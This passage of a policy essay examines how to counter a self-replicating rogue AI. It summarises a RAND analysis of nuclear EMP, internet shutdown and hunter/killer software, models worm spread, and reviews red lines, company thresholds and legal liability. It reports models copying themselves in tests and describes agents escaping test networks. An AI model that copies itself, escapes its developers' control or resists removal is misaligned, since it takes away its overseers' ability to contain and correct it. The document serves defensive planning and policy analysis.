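*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a far worse emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

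One is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so the AI's data centres might survive while people lost their electricity. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option may not be viable.

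Another option is to shut down the internet. The companies that run its main networks could stop announcing routes to one another, but many of them are outside the United States. Authorities could instead disable the servers at the top of the system that translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them American. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. People could also disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest of these buildings, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,500 such buildings and many private links bypass them.

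Any shutdown of the internet would do enormous economic damage and could endanger lives, because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from each machine and organise this without the internet.

The last option is to release other software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself, evolve and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would track down and delete the rogue AI's copies. It could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could hijack. But restricting the hunter/killer AI enough to keep it under control might make it too weak to win. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative.

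Welchia is another reason for doubt, because it overloaded networks while doing roughly what its author seems to have wanted. Digital vermin would overload machines on purpose. Vermeer treats an off switch for them as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. If the vermin outlasted the emergency, they would themselves be persistent, evolving software that nobody controlled.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI of this kind, so governments should plan together and focus on prevention. His argument is convincing for the case he studies, but he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. Such measures would matter much more against weaker software. For example, shutting down the internet to stop a botnet of hijacked TV boxes would almost certainly do more harm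 than the botnet.

### Could better defence be enough?

On a more hopeful view, defenders only need to keep the reproduction number, R, below 1, rather than find every copy. AI could help them by finding weaknesses early, writing patches and spotting intrusions.

Suppose an infected machine would infect 0.3 others a day if all of them were vulnerable, and that it stays infected for 20 days on average. R is then 0.3 × 20 = 6. If only a share s of machines is vulnerable and an infection lasts D days,

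R = 0.3 × s × D.

| Defence | Share of machines vulnerable | Days infected | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual | 100% | 20 | 6 |
| Patching protects half the machines | 50% | 20 | 3 |
| Owners find infections four times as fast | 100% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 50% | 5 | 0.75 |

The worm dies out only with both improvements. With R at 0.75 and infections lasting five days, the number of infected machines falls by about 5% a day, so it halves every two weeks. At that rate, a million infections would take around nine months to disappear.

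The example supports the hopeful view only if the averages apply to everyone. Suppose instead that 80% of machines have perfect protection, while the other 20% are neglected devices that nobody patches and that stay infected for 100 days. A worm that picks its targets at random will waste four-fifths of its attempts, but R among the neglected devices is

0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6,

exactly what it was without any extra defence. To bring it below 1, somebody would have to clean those devices within about 17 days or reduce their share of all machines from 20% to about 3%. AI tools for professional security teams would do neither, because these devices have no security team. Their owners might be helped more by updates that install themselves.

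An AI worm that could use newly published flaws would also make it harder to keep the share of vulnerable machines low. A delay like the Navy's month of testing would become more dangerous, but skipping the tests is also risky because a faulty patch can disable thousands of machines. AI might help most here by speeding up the tests.

### Red lines and company thresholds

International statements have focused more on prevention than on clean-up. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approved and assisted. In September 2025, a public appeal launched at the United Nations gave self-replication as an example of a "red line" and asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Neither statement is legally binding.

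The Beijing statement sets a limit on what AI systems should be able to do, and some open-weight models have arguably exceeded it already. In the Fudan and Palisade tests, people told the models to copy themselves, but the models then did it without help.

Leading AI companies have relaxed their policies on self-replication. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold with a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing but does not automatically require stricter protection. OpenAI downgraded the risk in April 2025. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included a threshold for AI that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company left this threshold out of the next version, in February 2025.

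All three companies kept thresholds for AI that can speed up AI research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept them for hacking. These cover some of the same danger, since a model that is very good at either could probably copy itself. But a company that waited for those thresholds might act too late, because Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself even though it is far from the best model at research or hacking.

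### Who is legally responsible?

Robert Morris was one of the first people convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He argued that he had not meant his worm to do damage. In 1991 an appeals court ruled that this did not matter, because prosecutors had to prove only that he had meant to enter the computers without permission. He received probation, community service and a fine.

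The same reasoning would cover a person who released an AI worm as an experiment. It fits less well if an AI company's agents break out of a test, because the testers may not have meant them to enter anyone else's computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 raises a similar problem, since its main offences require the accused to know that they have no permission. A victim could instead sue the company for negligence, but would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care.

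Threats of punishment or retaliation can deter criminals and states from a deliberate release, but they depend on knowing who did it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correctly identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. If officials blamed another government for an escaped agent's actions, they might start a conflict without stopping the agent.

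Developers can do the most about accidental escape and rogue replication. They can isolate test networks, guard their models' weights and make sure staff act on alarms. These safeguards matter much less once a capable model is public.

Punishment and developers' safeguards can do little about software that no longer has an owner, such as Mozi or an agent that has evolved on its own. But governments can reduce the number of machines it can run on. Since 2024 Britain has banned the sale of connected consumer devices that share a default password, the weakness that Mirai used. From December 2027 EU law will require manufacturers to provide security updates for most connected products. These rules apply mainly to new products, so older devices will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them, which took many years with Conficker.
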